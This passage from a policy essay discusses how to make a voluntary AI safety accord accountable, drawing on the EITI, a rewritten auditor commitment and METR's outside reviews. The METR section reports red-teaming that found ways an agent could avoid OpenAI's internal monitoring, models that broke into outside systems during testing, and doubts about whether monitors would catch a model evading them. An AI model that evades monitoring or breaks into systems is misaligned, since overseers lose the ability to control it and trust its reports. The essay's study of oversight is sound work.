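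The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has more experience with penalties than most voluntary schemes. Governments of countries rich in oil, gas or minerals have joined it since the early 2000s. Each publishes what extractive companies paid and what the state received, and an independent administrator has traditionally compared the two figures. A separate process, validation, then checks whether the country meets the EITI's rules. The board, made up of governments, companies and civil society groups, can suspend or remove a country that does not.

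Suspension from the EITI has some force because membership brings benefits. *Norm Diffusion and Reputation* (David-Barrett and Okamura, 2016) found that countries received more aid as they progressed through the EITI's stages, and that corruption fell somewhat. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) found that, on most measures of governance and development, the first 16 countries to pass validation did no better afterward than before, and no better than other countries. The studies used different measures and comparisons, so they may both be right. A country can publish its oil revenues and become slightly less corrupt without becoming better governed overall.

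Suspension has affected governments very differently. The board suspended Iraq in 2017 for inadequate progress and lifted the suspension in 2019 after a new assessment. It suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society, and the government withdrew the next day. Azerbaijan was also in dispute with the Open Government Partnership over the same issue. Iraq could fix most of its problems through better reporting, while Azerbaijan would have had to ease its restrictions on critics.

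This suggests that suspension from an AI accord might persuade a company to publish a late audit, but probably not to cancel a profitable release. Suspension also works only if members lose something by it. Countries suspended from the EITI risked losing aid and investors' confidence. A government could create a similar risk for AI companies by buying models only from members in good standing, though the White House accord has no such term.

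### Rewriting "hire an external auditor"

Falla advised governments to specify the lead actor, the deliverables and the timeline for every commitment. If an imaginary signatory of the White House accord applied that advice to its promise to hire an external auditor, the result might be:

*By 31 October 2027, an auditor with no other business with the company will publish its opinion on whether the company's safety controls worked between January and June 2027, during training, internal use and public release, and the company will publish its reply.*

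| Milestone | Due | Owner | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the auditor and sign the contract | 31 December 2026 | Chair of the independent board committee | Name, fee, scope and any other ties |
| Set the standards for the audit | 31 January 2027 | Auditor | The standards |
| Confirm access to staff, records and unreleased models | 31 March 2027 | Chief security officer | A statement by the auditor |
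| Deliver the full report to the board committee | 31 August 2027 | Auditor | Date of delivery |
| Publish a summary, including the number of unsolved problems and whether the company removed anything important | 30 September 2027 | Auditor | The summary |
| Reply with a date for each repair | 31 October 2027 | Chief executive | The reply |

The next table grades both versions on the Independent Reporting Mechanism's completion scale, as of 31 October 2027.

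| What has happened | "Hire an external auditor" | Rewritten commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The company discloses nothing and doesn't answer the reviewer | No evidence available | No evidence available |
| The company announces a signed contract, but no report appears | Complete | Limited |
| The board receives a report, but nobody publishes a summary | Complete | Limited or substantial |
| The auditor publishes a summary, but the company doesn't reply | Complete | Substantial |
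| The auditor publishes a summary and the company replies | Complete | Complete |

Under the original wording, a company that only signs a contract gets the same grade as one that goes through a full public audit. The rewritten version distinguishes them, but one grade is still debatable. If only the board sees the report, the company has met four of the six milestones, and a lenient reviewer might call that substantial completion. A stricter one would object that the purpose was to publish. The company could settle this beforehand by stating that completion counts as substantial only if a summary is published.

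If the auditor reported that half the controls had failed and the company published a reply, the company would still earn a grade of "complete", because it would have kept its promise in full. The separate grade on early results would cover whether it then repaired them. A single audit would probably rate only "modest" for potential, because it doesn't commit the company to another.

The rewritten commitment is harder on the company than the original, because the auditor needs months of access and the summary could be embarrassing. That is probably why the published terms only require the company to hire an auditor.

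### What outside reviewers can deliver now

METR, the research group that indexes company frameworks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews give some idea of what an auditor could achieve under the accord.

Outside reviewers can catch errors in a company's risk assessment. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

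METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

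The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to give reviewers the full text. But the public still has to take their criticism on trust, as it would a reassurance from the company.

The review had other limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the company's argument but not search for evidence it had omitted. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but a company facing a more damaging review might use those powers.

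On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR published two reports on 5 November, both based on wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most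 informative. So a reviewer can now publish a disagreement with the company, but readers may not see the evidence behind it.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. While gathering material for METR's review, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

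The clearest change in practice followed a review of OpenAI. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also reported that reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and reward, were not monitored when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It might have done so without the review, but the researchers had identified a specific gap that the company could close.

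These reviews suggest that outsiders can already find mistakes, test particular controls and publish disagreements, but they cannot certify that a company is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. She has worked on METR's investigations, and she wants reviewers to spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing new evidence. If she is right, an auditor hired in December 2026 could check whether a monitoring system ran as described, but not whether it would stop a model that was trying to evade it.

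### Secrecy and independence

Companies withhold evidence to protect trade secrets as well as security. In November Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even someone who cares only about safety might accept such redactions if speeding up rivals would make the race more dangerous.

Neither reason justifies keeping information from the reviewer. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and refers to the most sensitive unreleased models by codename. These reasons also do not justify hiding that something is missing. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also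 assessed the redactions Anthropic proposed for an earlier report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work.

An accord could require all of this without much burden, but readers still couldn't judge the redacted evidence for themselves. A second reviewer with full access, perhaps from a government, could check whether each redaction was necessary.

Some critics doubt the reviewers' independence more than the companies' openness. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as the company chooses to give it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would have to step aside for some kinds of personal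 relationship. METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use.

METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, and Anthropic widened METR's access during that period. But METR's position is still insecure, because if Anthropic withdrew that access after a more critical report, nothing in the White House accord would stop the company from hiring a friendlier reviewer.

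No single government can dismiss the Independent Reporting Mechanism. An AI accord could give its auditors similar independence by having signatories pay into a common fund and a separate panel assign auditors for fixed terms. A company that ended an auditor's access early would have to explain why in public. Publishing the evidence would also help because, as Cotra points out, it lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

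There may also be too few qualified reviewers. If each of the accord's six signatories took six embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people, as many as the EU's AI Office had in its model evaluation unit last summer. METR has already worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. But a one-month pilot is much easier to staff than permanent teams.

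### The standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that might solve some of these problems. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

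The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier. At first, companies would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies so that nobody could train a model to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the US. In an emergency, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

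Most of the money would probably come from industry. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

Unlike the White House accord, this design would hold all companies to the same standards, prevent them from picking their own reviewers, and, in the second stage, attach real consequences to failing. It also partly answers the objection about competition, because a common test delays every company equally. Foreign companies might refuse to take part, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only reason Hassabis gives them to cooperate is access to the American market. That access would matter more to a company with many American customers than to one that sells mainly in China.

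The voluntary first stage is the weak point of Hassabis's plan. FINRA has authority over brokers because they generally have to belong to it to deal with the public, and it can fine or expel them. A voluntary AI body would have neither power. Responsible Care also began with voluntary codes, and King and Lenox's findings give little reason to expect much from that stage. Hassabis sets no date for moving to the second stage, and the companies might come to prefer staying in the first.

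An accord would also need a requirement that the body publish its findings, which the essay leaves out. The essay's proposed review 30 days before release would come too late to catch failures during training or internal testing, when the 2026 break-ins happened. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to notice those failures.

Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026 and said the other leading developers agreed with the idea at a high level, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A week later, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing how to create it in mid-September, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The body is not known to have opened, but the signatories of the White House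 accord promised to meet and set standards, which could serve as a start.

The companies' leaders disagree about how much power the government should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that, from its first day, can block a release as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an American-led international forum that certifies countries, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An industry body could begin sooner than either, but the companies would probably have more influence over it than over the other two.

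A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that this would create a market for expertise outside the companies, and that insurers could eventually use the results to price AI risks. OpenAI supports the bill. Licensing would address the organisations' qualifications, but they would still have an incentive to please the companies they audit if those companies could choose among them.

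Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurement standards, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. The rewritten auditor commitment covers some of this. It assigns responsibility and requires the company to give dates for repairs, but it does not force the company to make them.

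### Where companies differ from governments

Some causes of failure in open government should be less common in companies. A ministry often cannot make another ministry act, but a chief executive can usually order a department to cooperate with an auditor. If an AI company's safety team reports in 2027 that it lacked the authority to examine a model, the most likely explanation is that the company's leaders didn't want the team to examine it.

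Competition gives companies a reason to break a promise to delay a release, but it is a poor excuse for failing to name an auditor or publish a summary. A company that blames its rivals for such a failure should have to explain how disclosure would have driven customers away.

Companies also restructure more easily than countries, as the switch from xAI to SpaceX on the White House's list suggests. After a merger, a company could lose track of its promises, as governments do after a reshuffle, or argue that the new owner never signed. A clause that passes every commitment on to whoever controls the models would prevent this without burdening the present signatories.
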